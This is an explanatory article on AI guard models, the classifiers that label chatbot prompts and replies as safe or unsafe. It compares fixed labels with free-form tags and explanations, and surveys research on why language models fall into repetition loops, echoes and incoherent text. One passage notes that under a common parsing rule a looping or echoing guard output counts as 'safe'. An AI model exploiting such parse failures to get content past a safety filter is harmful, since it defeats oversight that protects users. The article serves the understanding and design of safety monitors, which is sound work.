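# Free-form tags and fixed labels in guard models: how the output format affects repetitive and incoherent text

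## What is a guard model, and in what formats can it answer?

A guard model is a language model that labels the prompts or replies of another AI system as safe or unsafe. Developers use it as a filter to check each user's message before the main model answers, each reply before the user sees it, or both. It can judge a single prompt, a single reply or a whole conversation. The verdict is the part of the guard's answer that software acts on, for instance by blocking a message labelled "unsafe".

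Some guards must choose from a fixed label set, a list of permitted answers, while others write explanations or make up names for the risks they find. Language models sometimes produce text that repeats itself, copies its input or stops making sense, and a guard that writes at length has more chances to do so. It is less certain that looser formats cause these failures, since much of the evidence comes from language models in general and not from guards.

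### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a unit from its vocabulary, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. At every step the model gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks a token, and the program appends it to the text. The model computes the next scores from this longer text, so what it has already written influences what it writes next.

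Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a guard had only three tokens with which to begin its answer: "safe" with a score of 2, "unsafe" with 1 and "The" with 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 "safe" rises to 87% and "The" falls below 2%. At temperature 2 "The" climbs to 19%, and an answer that begins with "The" is probably going to be a sentence and not a label.

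A guard model stops writing when the decoding rule picks a special end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit. The sample code in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation for a current guard, illustrates ordinary settings. One script uses greedy decoding and allows 100 tokens for an answer made up of labels. Another, in which the guard reasons before it answers, allows 500 tokens at a temperature of 0.01. This temperature is nearly equivalent to greedy decoding, because a token that scores one point higher than another becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as probable. The limit matters more in the second script because the label comes last, so a guard that runs out of tokens while reasoning gives no verdict.

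### Llama Guard's prompt and answer

Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known guard with a fixed label set. Meta made it by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. Meta's in-house red team, specialists who probe models for failures, labelled 13,997 prompts and replies. Meta used three quarters of these for training and the rest for evaluation.

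The guard's own prompt has four parts, shown in the current template in Meta's documentation for version 4. The first states the task, which is to check for unsafe content in messages from either the user or the "agent", meaning the main model. The second lists the categories, from S1 (Violent Crimes) to S14 (Code Interpreter Abuse), and the operator can include a longer description of each. The third is the conversation. The operator must leave out the reply when checking a user's message, but include both when checking the reply, because the user's message supplies context. The fourth is an instruction to assess only the latest message from the chosen role. The first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line must list the violated categories, separated by commas.

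A complete answer is either the single word "safe" or "unsafe" with category codes such as "S1,S2" on the line below. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The guard labels the question "safe" and the reply "unsafe", adding "O3", the code for Criminal Planning in the first version's list of six categories. In that version, "safe" and "unsafe" were each a single token, so a program could read the decision and the guard's confidence in it from the first token alone.

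Training, not architecture, keeps the model to these answers. Inan and colleagues gave the same task to Llama 2 without the extra training, using ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot conversations. It produced only malformed outputs instead of "safe" or "unsafe", so they set its score to zero. Llama Guard scored 0.626 out of 1. They write that they trained the guard for classification, "with a rather limited output space", but that as a language model it "can be prompted with any text to provide a completion". If used as a chatbot, it may generate unsafe language. To guarantee the format, an operator has to add constrained decoding, which blocks every token the format does not allow.

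During training, Llama Guard's developers shuffled the category numbers so that the model would take the meaning of a code from the prompt and not from memory. They also removed categories at random, and when they removed every category that an example violated, they changed its correct answer to "safe". An operator can therefore supply a different list, and Meta's documentation explains how. Yet *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark paper with a table of guards, marks every version of Llama Guard as lacking custom risk categories. Early measurements explain some of the disagreement, because they show that a new list alone changes the guard's judgments rather little. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, putting OpenAI's categories into the prompt raised Llama Guard's score only from 0.837 to 0.847, and worked examples brought it to 0.872.

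### Current versions and rivals

Llama Guard 4, the newest version, has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text and came out on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025). *PGuard* (2026), published in November, still uses it as a baseline, along with Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard from Alibaba, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and the multilingual PolyGuard. More recent guards include OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (June 2026) and Mistral AI's Shieldstral (August 2026).

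A guard model's age and size don't reliably predict how well it works. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guards on 79,331 prompts. Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters, caught 84% of the unsafe prompts, while Llama Guard 4 caught 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, caught 25%. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of "unsafe". About 85% of the prompts came from a single collection of text scored for toxicity, and the benchmark counts profanity and harassment as unsafe, but Llama Guard has no separate category for either. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", and its figure drops to 47% if that label counts as safe.

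### From closed formats to open ones

In the most closed format, the guard writes no text and instead uses a classification head, a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state into a fixed set of probabilities. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a "Stream" variant with one head for prompts and another for replies. Each head gives probabilities for the three severity levels and for the risk categories, and the reply head recalculates them for every token the main model writes. This kind of guard cannot get stuck repeating text, though it can still misjudge a message.

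The guard model in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model's vocabulary but uses only the scores for "yes" and "no", which it converts into one number between 0 and 1. Although the model can't give a free-form answer, operators can word the policy freely. In *Introducing Shieldstral*, Mistral AI tells them to write it as a plain question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence.

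A guard that writes a label word generates a small amount of text. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard*, that model answers yes or no on three lines: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Llama Guard adds category codes to its label. The text-writing variant of Qwen3Guard writes out the category's name and, when it judges a reply, adds a line on whether the reply was a refusal. Software has to find these items in the output. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, used regular expressions (search patterns for text). *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard whose final category must be either "Safe" or a name or rule title from the policy in force for that request. The guard therefore chooses from a closed list, which the operator can change for each request.

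Guards that reason before they give a label have a much more open output format. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a model that reasons from a policy supplied by the user and then labels the content. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that operators can set to write only labels, add category names or begin with a reasoning trace. In the sample trace that NVIDIA publishes, a user asks about dietary supplements for lowering cholesterol. The guard quickly finds that the policy allows the question. More than half of the trace is then about the output format, mainly whether to leave out the line for a reply when there is no reply to label. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard instead gives its initial decision in the first token and adds an explanation only on request.

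The least constrained formats are free-form tags and free explanations. Free-form tags are short labels that the model words itself instead of choosing from a list. In a free explanation, the model comments on the judged text in no set form. If the explanation contains no separate verdict, a person or a second program has to work one out. Neither format is common among dedicated guards. Of the ten competing models that *Shieldstral* sorts by type of output, two return a score, six return a label, and two return a reason with a label.

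In a harmless invented conversation, a user asks whether to take cough syrup before or after a meal, and the assistant answers, "After a meal." Llama Guard's category S6, Specialized Advice, covers medical advice, so a guard that applied the category strictly could flag the reply. The following invented guard answers show how four of the formats differ.

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Classification head | probability of "unsafe": 0.64 |
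| Label plus category code | unsafe, with S6 on the next line |
| Reasoning followed by a label | The reply tells the user when to take a medicine. The policy rules out specialized medical advice. Verdict: unsafe |
| Free-form tag | medicine-timing tip |

A program can act immediately on a fixed label such as "unsafe", but it can't act on a free-form tag such as "medicine-timing tip" until someone has decided whether such tips are allowed. The same guard might also tag an identical reply differently the next time, for example as "dosage guidance".

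### Kinds of degenerate text

Degenerate text is output that no longer carries information. The examples below, also invented, show several forms it could take when a guard judges the cough-syrup reply.

A repetition loop repeats the same words until the output reaches its length limit, as in "medical advice, medical advice, medical advice, medical advice". Recursive phrasing keeps restating or nesting a phrase with small changes, as in "advice on the risk of advice about the risks of advising on risk". There is no sharp boundary between the two, because a recursive phrase becomes a loop when it stops changing.

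In an echo, the guard copies the text it was given to judge instead of assessing it. Here the guard would answer "After a meal." This is fluent English, so a check for garbled language would miss the failure. Word salad consists of real words without a coherent meaning, such as "syrup policy gently the unsafe of afternoon meals".

The effect of such an answer depends on the software that reads it. Mozilla.ai publishes a library that runs many guards through one interface. According to its documentation page *Llama Guard*, a message checked with version 3 of that model fails if the output contains "unsafe" and passes otherwise. Under this rule, the loop, the recursive phrase and the echo above would all count as "safe". The word salad would count as "unsafe", but only because it happens to contain that word. But for WildGuard, the same library records a parse failure and rejects the message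 if it cannot find a verdict that it needs.

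## Why does open-ended text fall into repetition?

Once a language model has written a phrase, it becomes more likely to write it again, and each copy raises the probability of the next. This effect, called self-reinforcement, explains why a repetition loop tends to run until the output reaches its length limit. Researchers disagree more about what starts a loop. Some attribute it to the training objective, some to repetition in the training text, and others to the trained network itself. Models that reason before answering also loop when they get stuck on a hard problem.

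### How a phrase reinforces itself

Suppose a model has written "I love oranges." and then begins its next sentence with "I love". Because "oranges" followed those words earlier, the model gives it a higher probability than it did the first time. If the decoding rule picks it, the text contains two copies of the sentence, which makes a third more likely. Such copying is often useful, because names and set phrases recur in real documents. But people almost never write a whole sentence twice in a row. In Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the rate is 0.02%.

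Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, from whom the example comes, measured the effect by building loops by hand. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and 1,000 from a corpus of books, and made another 1,000 by stringing random tokens together. They repeated each sentence 100 times and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters. For each copy they calculated the average probability of its tokens:

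TPₙ = (1/L) Σₗ P(token l of copy n | all the text before it)

where L is the number of tokens in the sentence. They also counted how many tokens had become more probable than in the original sentence, and how many of those were now the model's top choice.

A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. All three measures then rose with further copies until they levelled off. The random strings showed the effect too, so it doesn't depend on the sentence making sense. It was stronger for sentences with a high initial probability, where the measures levelled off after only a few copies.

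Newer models behave in the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested eleven models trained to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on passages repeated up to 200 times. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability per token of continuing the loop. By the end of the repetitions, the typical log-odds ranged from 6 to 18, depending on the model. Log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 99.75%.

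Part of the explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Researchers usually attribute copying to induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that during a loop some attention heads concentrate on a short stretch at the end of the text. By then this stretch consists of the repeated phrase, so the rest of the context has less influence on what comes next. (LoopGuard is a tool for interrupting loops and not a guard model.)

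The same process can produce recursive phrasing. In one example from Xu, Liu and colleagues, the model writes "the truth was not the truth was not the truth" and continues this way. The phrase ends with the words that begin it, so each copy begins the next and the sentence never reaches a natural stopping point.

### Why greedy decoding makes it worse

Greedy decoding strengthens loops in two ways. It builds sentences from the most probable tokens, and such sentences show the strongest self-reinforcement. It also removes the random draws that end loops under sampling, where the model occasionally picks a different word and the new sentence stops matching the old one. Once the repeating token is the top choice at every position, a greedy loop can't end.

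Xu and colleagues gave their model the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and let it write the next 100. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the output were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text. Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens (here 50), reduced this to 1.6%. Top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (here 0.9), reduced it to 1.4%.

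Guards often run with greedy or nearly greedy decoding, as in NVIDIA's sample scripts. This makes verdicts repeatable, but if a guard starts to loop while reasoning, it is unlikely to escape by randomly picking a different token.

### How long a loop lasts

The probability of completing one more copy of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a phrase of 10 tokens, each with a 0.99 chance of continuing the loop, it is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If this value, Q, stays the same from copy to copy, the chance of at least m further copies is Qᵐ. Adding up these chances for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the average number of further copies:

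Q + Q² + Q³ + … = Q / (1 − Q)

When Q is 0.90, the model writes about 9 more copies on average. If the chance per token rises to 0.999, Q becomes 0.99 and the average increases to about 99. The last column below shows how often such a loop would fill 500 tokens, the limit in NVIDIA's reasoning script.

| Chance of continuing, per token | Per 10-token copy | Average further copies | Chance of lasting 500 tokens |
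|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | about 1.5 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | about 9 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | about 99 | 61% |

A seemingly negligible increase in probability therefore makes a loop far more persistent. These figures also underestimate that persistence, because self-reinforcement raises Q with every copy.

They also assume that the model samples from its whole vocabulary. Chen and Wang show that top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to leave. When p is 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one the model can draw. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. The loop in the second row would end after about 9 copies on average under plain sampling, but with this setting it would never end. A low temperature makes locking easier. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before the top-p rule, a probability of 0.823 is enough to lock a position.

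In their tests on eleven models, top-p sampling at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages through the last ten copies, and plain sampling locked none. But a loop can use up the available tokens without being locked. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and lists, with 360 attempts per model and a limit of 3,000 tokens per attempt. Under the developers' recommended settings, 59 attempts by Qwen3-4B and 54 by Llama-3.1-8B looped to the limit. With the same temperature of 0.6 but no top-p rule, so that nothing could lock, the numbers were still 53 and 40. At temperature 1 they fell to 24 and 0.

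A verdict of one or two tokens ends before repetition can build up. When Llama Guard answers "safe", it generates only the label and the end-of-text token, so its answer contains no earlier copy to reinforce. Chen and Wang count a loop only when a span of at least four tokens occurs five times in a row and covers at least 60 tokens. A longer answer from Llama Guard could in principle loop, since the architecture doesn't prevent it from listing "S1" repeatedly, but a correct list has at most 14 codes.

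### What makes a model repeat itself in the first place?

Self-reinforcement starts only after a first repetition, and it doesn't explain why models copy so readily. One older explanation is the training objective, maximum likelihood. Training raises the probability of each next token in a human text, given the human text before it, but never scores a whole passage of the model's own writing. This would explain why a string of individually probable tokens can make a useless passage.

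Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the more basic cause is repetition in the training text. They measured repetition with rep-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that are duplicates. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by repetitiveness, split each dataset into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they generally amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

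To test whether this correlation is causal, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training on the full datasets, so that it had to predict the next word without relying on them. With greedy decoding, rep-2 on Wikitext-103 fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38.33%. The training objective was maximum likelihood throughout, which is strong evidence that the objective alone doesn't cause the repetition.

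Li and colleagues then applied the same test to rival theories. One theory attributes repetition to "high-inflow" words, which many other words tend to lead to. Its remedy merges pairs of them into single units. Merging all such pairs affected 31.1% of the training words and lowered rep-2 to 41.91%. Merging only the pairs that were repeated affected 8.1% of the words and did nearly as well, at 43.62%. When they merged an equal number of random high-inflow pairs, rep-2 rose to 52.41%. The remedy seems to work mostly because it happens to remove repetition from the data.

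They treat self-reinforcement as a by-product of the same learning. When a topic word has appeared once in a real article, it is likely to appear again, and a model that copies it will predict the article better. Li and colleagues checked this by hiding earlier occurrences of words from a trained model. The probability of topic words dropped noticeably, while that of grammatical words such as "the" hardly changed. Copying is thus a skill with a real use, and taking it away has a price. The model trained with hidden repetitions had a perplexity of 28.26 on real text, against 21.98 for the ordinary one. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

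The data account also helps explain why chatbots loop less than the raw models behind them. Without further training, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a rep-2 of 47.79%. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, the figure fell to 15.08%. Fine-tuning it instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, with about twice as much repetition, raised the figure to 54.10%. The effect of instruction training therefore depends heavily on the content of the examples. Guards learn from short answers in a fixed layout, which should leave little repetition to imitate, although Li and colleagues didn't test any guard models. Increasing model size helped only up to a point. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but was still high at 66 billion.

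A third group of researchers looks for the cause in the trained network, such as its copying circuits. If training data alone determined repetition, different models trained on the same text should behave alike. With this in mind, Vera Zúñiga (2026) examined 17 existing models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. The test gives a model two random tokens, takes its most probable next token, then gives it the latest two tokens and repeats the process. It runs from 96 random starts and counts how many end in one token that repeats forever.

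Pythia and GPT-Neo are model families from the same laboratory, with the same general design and training corpus, The Pile. Yet in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 43% of the runs ended in a repeating token, compared with 5% in a GPT-Neo model with 125 million. Across all sizes tested, the rate was between 37% and 80% for Pythia and never above about 5% for GPT-Neo. The line-break token was the most common destination in every model except the smallest GPT-Neo. A line break led to another line break in Pythia but to a different token in GPT-Neo.

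This shows that the corpus and the number of parameters don't fully determine whether a model falls into repetition. It doesn't refute the data account, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges, because Li and colleagues changed the training data and measured the result, while the census only compares finished models. The two families also differ in other ways, such as the order in which they saw the data. A comparison of Pythia models trained with and without near-duplicate documents found little change (46% and 43%), but the version without duplicates went through its smaller corpus almost one and a half times, which put some repetition back into its training data.

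The test is also very different from normal use. When Vera Zúñiga gave models 16 tokens of context instead of two, the share of stuck runs fell to zero in four of the six models, and adding nine tokens of introductory text could change a model's classification. A guard reads a policy and a conversation before it writes anything, so we can't use these percentages to predict how often it will loop. The most plausible reading of both studies is that models learn to copy because of their training data, and that networks differ in how easily copying turns into a loop.

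### Why reasoning models loop

By 2023 the problem seemed to be fading, since chatbots such as ChatGPT rarely looped. It returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times.

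All the models looped at low temperature. With greedy decoding, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time, and one with 32 billion looped 37% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the written reasoning of a larger model called QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher did so in 4%. The two rates would match if the student had learned the teacher's behaviour perfectly, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping. The student also looped more often on harder problems, with rates of 51% on the hardest and 13% on the easiest.

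An experiment with small models trained on an artificial maze tested how imperfect learning could produce loops. A path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable action, so a model that had learned perfectly would always move forward. But the right branch is hard to learn, and a model that can't tell the five apart divides the 0.7 among them, giving each 0.14. Going back, at 0.3, is then the most probable action, so the model returns to the start every time it reaches the junction. More generally, if the easy action has probability p and the model can't tell n hard ones apart, each hard one gets (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared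 with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random.

Restating a known fact or restarting a calculation in a long chain of thought is like going back in the maze. Raising the temperature made the loops rarer, but the model still hadn't learned the right branch. In a version of the maze whose training examples also explored wrong branches, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

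In a further experiment that connects this work to the data account, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the junction forever. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas it stayed roughly constant without these examples. A tiny amount of endlessly repeated text in the training data may be enough to produce self-reinforcement, though a maze is much simpler than language.

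In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that when real models fall into a loop, the meaning starts to repeat before the wording does. A model that can't solve a problem tries the same idea again in different words, often starting its sentences with "But" or "Wait". It attends unusually strongly to its earlier uses of these words, and eventually the sentences become identical. The uncertainty in its next-token predictions then drops almost to zero. Loops of repeated digits instead come mostly from arithmetic with very long expansions, such as long division.

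Duan and colleagues also built a benchmark of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The table compares it with two ordinary tests, the 2025 AIME problems and SuperGPQA, a broad set of difficult questions.

| Model | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | Loop-inducing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 7.5% | 62.0% |
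| Qwen3-8B | 3.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.3% | 2.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 0% | 0% | 4.7% |

The kind of task clearly has a large effect on looping, but the role of model size is less settled. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between size and looping, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in a family loop less. The new data fit both findings, depending on the model family. Among the DeepSeek models based on Qwen, the looping rate on loop-inducing tasks fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stayed close to 30% at every size.

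Repetition can take up much of what a small reasoning model writes. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought at the blank lines and marked every chunk that meant nearly the same as an earlier one. They call these chunks "word salad", although the text is repetitive rather than incoherent. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they made up 57% to 63% of the tokens that three small DeepSeek-R1 models generated with greedy decoding.

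These results are for small models at their worst setting. On the same questions, 73% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks were repetitive with greedy decoding and 25% at temperature 0.6. On grade-school arithmetic at 0.6, 8% were repetitive. Xie and colleagues say that a model is unlikely to escape a loop once it has begun. Their greedy results on the science questions support this, since 96% of the 7-billion-parameter model's chunks after a loop began were repetitive. At temperature 0.6, 43% were, so the model escaped fairly often.

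A guard that reasons before it gives a label has some of this risk too. Deciding whether a message breaks a policy is usually easier than solving a contest problem, and the chain of thought is far shorter. The closest equivalent to getting stuck on a contest problem would be a case that the policy doesn't settle, or an unclear instruction about how to answer. In NVIDIA's sample trace, the guard spends time on a question about the answer format but still reaches a verdict.

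### From models without a task to guards with a precise one

If open-endedness itself encourages repetition, a more tightly defined task should reduce it. Riley and Chiang (2022) tested this in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*. Earlier work had compared translation with story writing, but those tasks differ in many respects. Riley and Chiang varied only how tightly the task constrained the output, from translation at one end to free generation at the other. Repetition decreased smoothly as the task became more constrained. Repetition affected the model's single most probable output but not its whole range of possible outputs, which agrees with the finding that greedy decoding produces the most repetition.

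Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 nearly unconstrained texts from 16 models for *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026). For each text, a model received only a short opening such as "Actually," and wrote up to 4,096 tokens. Kwon and Zou left out the chat template, the markup that shows a model where the user's message begins and ends. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least 10 characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. Overall, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek's models to 10.3% for Qwen's. More than 96% of these loops continued to the token limit.

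A guard's verdicts should not be expected to fail in the same way 6.8% of the time, because a guard has a policy to apply, a text to judge and an instruction about how to answer. A chat template alone changed the models' behaviour. When given the opening "Let's think step by step." inside a template, they often replied briefly to ask what the user wanted to think about. The loops also began late, after an average of about 3,000 characters in DeepSeek's texts and over 6,000 in those from Qwen and gpt-oss. By comparison, the verdict "safe" has four characters, and a 500-token explanation in English has roughly 2,000.

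On the other hand, the figure could be higher for guards, because Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature 1, which discourages loops, while many guards decode greedily. Their definition also covers only exact repetition, so it excludes text that drifts into nonsense without repeating itself. The study does show that recent models can still fall into loops when they write at length with little guidance, and that the rate varies more than fivefold between model families.

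A strict layout doesn't always prevent loops, however. In Chen and Wang's tests with recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its answers to prompts for structured output and in none of its answers to prompts for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16% and 7%. These results don't necessarily contradict Riley and Chiang, because the two studies deal with different kinds of constraint. In translation, the source text largely determines what the model should write and when it should stop. A request for a long table determines only the layout, which is itself repetitive because every row has the same form.

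A guard's label is more like a translation, since the policy and the judged text leave few correct answers. An open-ended list of free-form tags is more like the table, because each tag follows the same pattern and the format doesn't specify how many to write. This is unlikely to matter much with three tags, but a guard that can keep adding tags until it reaches the length limit can get stuck repeating them.

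## Why would a guard repeat the text it is judging?

An echo copies the prompt, while a repetition loop copies the model's own output. The model processes the prompt and its output as one continuous text, so the circuits that copy from one can also copy from the other. This is a plausible mechanism for echoes, although there are few documented cases in guards. There is better evidence that guards make a different mistake, answering the user's request instead of judging it.

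### How an induction head copies

Induction heads work with an attention head in an earlier layer, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then finds a token whose record matches the latest token, and makes that token more likely to come next.

Suppose a guard that writes free-form tags reads the text "cough syrup after a meal" and begins its tag with "cough". If each word is one token, the induction circuit makes "syrup" more likely to come next, because "syrup" followed "cough" in the judged text.

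| Latest token | Match in the judged text | Token that becomes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| cough | "syrup", which has "cough" before it | syrup |
| syrup | "after", which has "syrup" before it | after |
| after | "a", which has "after" before it | a |
| a | "meal", which has "a" before it | meal |

"Cough syrup" would be a reasonable tag if the guard stopped there. The induction head raises the score of "after", but other parts of the model may raise the score of the end-of-text token or a word such as "advice".

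The rule works for any tokens, even random ones. Olsson and colleagues also found heads that complete approximate patterns, where the new words only resemble the old ones. These heads might contribute to recursive phrasing.

Models learn to copy because it helps them predict text. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes models trained without this incentive. Their training score left out every token that an induction head could predict correctly. Their accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's in one version and 89% lower in another. They also did worse on most tasks that require extracting an answer from the prompt.

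### How the first word gets copied

An induction head needs a matching token to start from, so it doesn't explain why a guard would begin with "cough". A simpler effect, contextual entrainment, may help explain it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives this name to its finding that a word becomes more probable merely because it has appeared in the prompt. The effect occurred in all five models tested, even when the word was random and unrelated to the question.

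In one test, Niu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for a country's capital after an irrelevant sentence about another country's capital. The irrelevant sentence raised the other capital's average rank among the possible next tokens from about 1,757th to about 38th. When the researchers switched off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen for their role in this effect, the other capital reached only about 1,290th. The model still did nearly as well on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation.

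The correct answer ranked first on average throughout, so entrainment usually isn't strong enough to decide the output. Niu and colleagues report that distracting words typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that the context can multiply it by 10 to 100. If a guard gives "safe" a probability of 95%, a word that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is still much less likely than "safe".

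Entrainment can even help a guard with fixed labels, because its instructions contain the words "safe" and "unsafe". A guard that makes up its own tags has no list to copy from, and a good tag often reuses a word from the judged text. That word gives the induction head its starting point. Applying these experiments to guards is an inference, since Niu and colleagues tested general language models.

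### Switching the copying off

Induction heads and individual neurons both contribute to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for neurons that become more active when a text starts to repeat itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron, they took its average activation over the first 30 tokens of the repetition and subtracted its average over the 30 tokens before it. They called the neurons with the largest differences "repetition neurons".

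Setting these neurons to zero when the repetition began reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, so most of the repetition has other causes. In the reverse experiment, Hiraoka and Inui raised the neurons' activation partway through texts that had not been repetitive. In an example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its current sentence and then copied sentences from before the intervention, which is closer to an echo than getting stuck on its latest words. Raising the activation of random neurons also caused a good deal of repetition, though less, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

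Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested both components in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to classify a new sequence, for instance by whether its letters formed a repeating pattern such as XHXH. They then switched off parts of the model and measured recall, the share of patterned sequences it classified correctly. The table shows the range of recall across five such tasks.

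| Parts switched off | Fall in recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers | 2 to 7 |
| 250 repetition neurons in the last layers | 38 to 68 |
| 31 induction heads (3% of all heads) | 53 to 77 |

Switching off the induction heads together with the last-layer neurons lowered recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the damage to pattern recognition. Recall on sequences without a pattern generally rose, so part of the drop came from the model answering "no pattern" more often.

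Doan and colleagues also applied the same interventions to 100 texts in which the model had repeated itself. Switching off the last-layer neurons reduced the repetition by up to 40%. Removing the 31 induction heads also reduced it sharply, but removing more heads brought some of it back. *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had made the stronger claim that induction heads crowd out all other heads during a loop. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025.

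A guard developer can't simply remove the copying circuits, because a model also uses them to follow the examples in its prompt. The middle-layer neurons look like a better target, since switching them off reduced repetition and did little harm elsewhere. Doan and colleagues didn't try this on a guard. In their closest test, sentiment classification with five examples, the model's score rose from 0.889 to 0.896 out of 1 with the middle-layer neurons off and fell to 0.857 with the last-layer neurons off.

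### Copied and spontaneous repetition

A loop that a model falls into on its own may work differently from one it copies from the prompt. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared the two in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and with greedy decoding it fell into repetition in 82% of cases. For each of these cases, they made a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated words, so any difference had to be in how the model produced them.

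After an ordinary sentence, the model's confidence in the repeated phrase was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the doubled phrase, its confidence was low at first and rose steeply around the second repetition. A few heads contributed most of the effect, and some counteracted it. Under top-p sampling, the spontaneous loops often changed to a different phrase but still repeated, while the copied ones mostly kept the same words.

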